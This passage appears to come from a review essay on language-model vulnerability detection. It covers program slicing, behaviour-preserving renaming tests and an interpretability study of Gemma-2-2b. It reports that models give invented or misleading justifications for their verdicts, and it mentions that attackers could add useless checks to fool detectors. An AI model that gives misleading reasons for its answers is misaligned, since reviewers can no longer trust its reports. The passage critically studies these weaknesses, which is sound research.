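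Another graph-based system, in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026), identified the right function in 287 of 300 malicious packages, according to labels four of the researchers made by hand. Identifying functions this way shows where to look, but it explains the graph network's output, not the language model's.

Neither system uses slices in Weiser's sense. No study has compared a model's explanations of the same code with and without slicing. Lira and colleagues had a practitioner rate explanations, but only for functions shown without their callers or callees. Researchers could test the effect of slicing by having reviewers rate both sets of explanations blind, then deleting the lines each explanation cites and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

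### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that researchers commonly report models giving invented or misleading justifications, including models that reason step by step. Models asked to check their own work have also made wrong corrections and contradicted themselves.

One way to look for hidden reasons behind a model's answer is to change something in the code that should not affect it. Renaming `total` to `x7` throughout the invoice function leaves its behaviour the same, so a detector that changes its verdict must have relied on the name. Risse and Böhme (2024) ran such tests on the vulnerability detectors of the time, and Lekssays and colleagues summarise the result as overfitting to unrelated features. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* describes a newer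 version for fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, with seven changes that preserve a program's behaviour, including random parameter names and random comments.

Slicing removes comments, so misleading ones can't affect the model, but it keeps the names in every remaining statement, and the model still reads them. Lekssays and colleagues argue that slices naturally resist such surface changes because the slicer follows relationships in the code. That is true of the slicer, but their own detector, which read slices, missed many more flaws when parameters had random names.

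Other researchers look inside the model for the real reasons behind its answers. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, studied Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. The attention heads that best separated the two groups focused more sharply on the safe functions. The researchers call these heads safety detectors and propose that the model detects signs of safe code, such as bounds checks, and reports a vulnerability when there are none.

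They then disabled parts of the model and measured the effect on functions it had originally classified correctly.

| Part disabled | Vulnerable functions still caught | Safe functions still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in the first layer | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The experiment shows that these parts affect the verdict, but its results do not fit the safety-detector explanation well. The head in the last row is one of the five the researchers identified as safety detectors. If the model reported a vulnerability whenever such heads found nothing, disabling one should have made it call more code vulnerable. Instead, the model caught fewer vulnerable functions and still recognised almost all the safe ones.

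The baseline is 100% because the researchers tested only functions that the model had got right. The percentages are consistent with a set of 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If those were all its correct answers, the model had missed about two thirds of the vulnerable functions. The researchers say that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity, but that figure comes from tracing a single function. They acknowledge that other models may work differently, and they did not compare the internal evidence with explanations written by the model.

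If a model does judge code by its visible safety checks, slicing could help or hurt, though nobody has tested either effect. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that an attacker could add useless checks to make vulnerable code look safe. A backward slice from the dangerous operation would remove any check that cannot affect that operation. But a slice that stops at the edge of a function can also leave out a real check in the caller, like the one in `bill_customer`, and make safe code look vulnerable.
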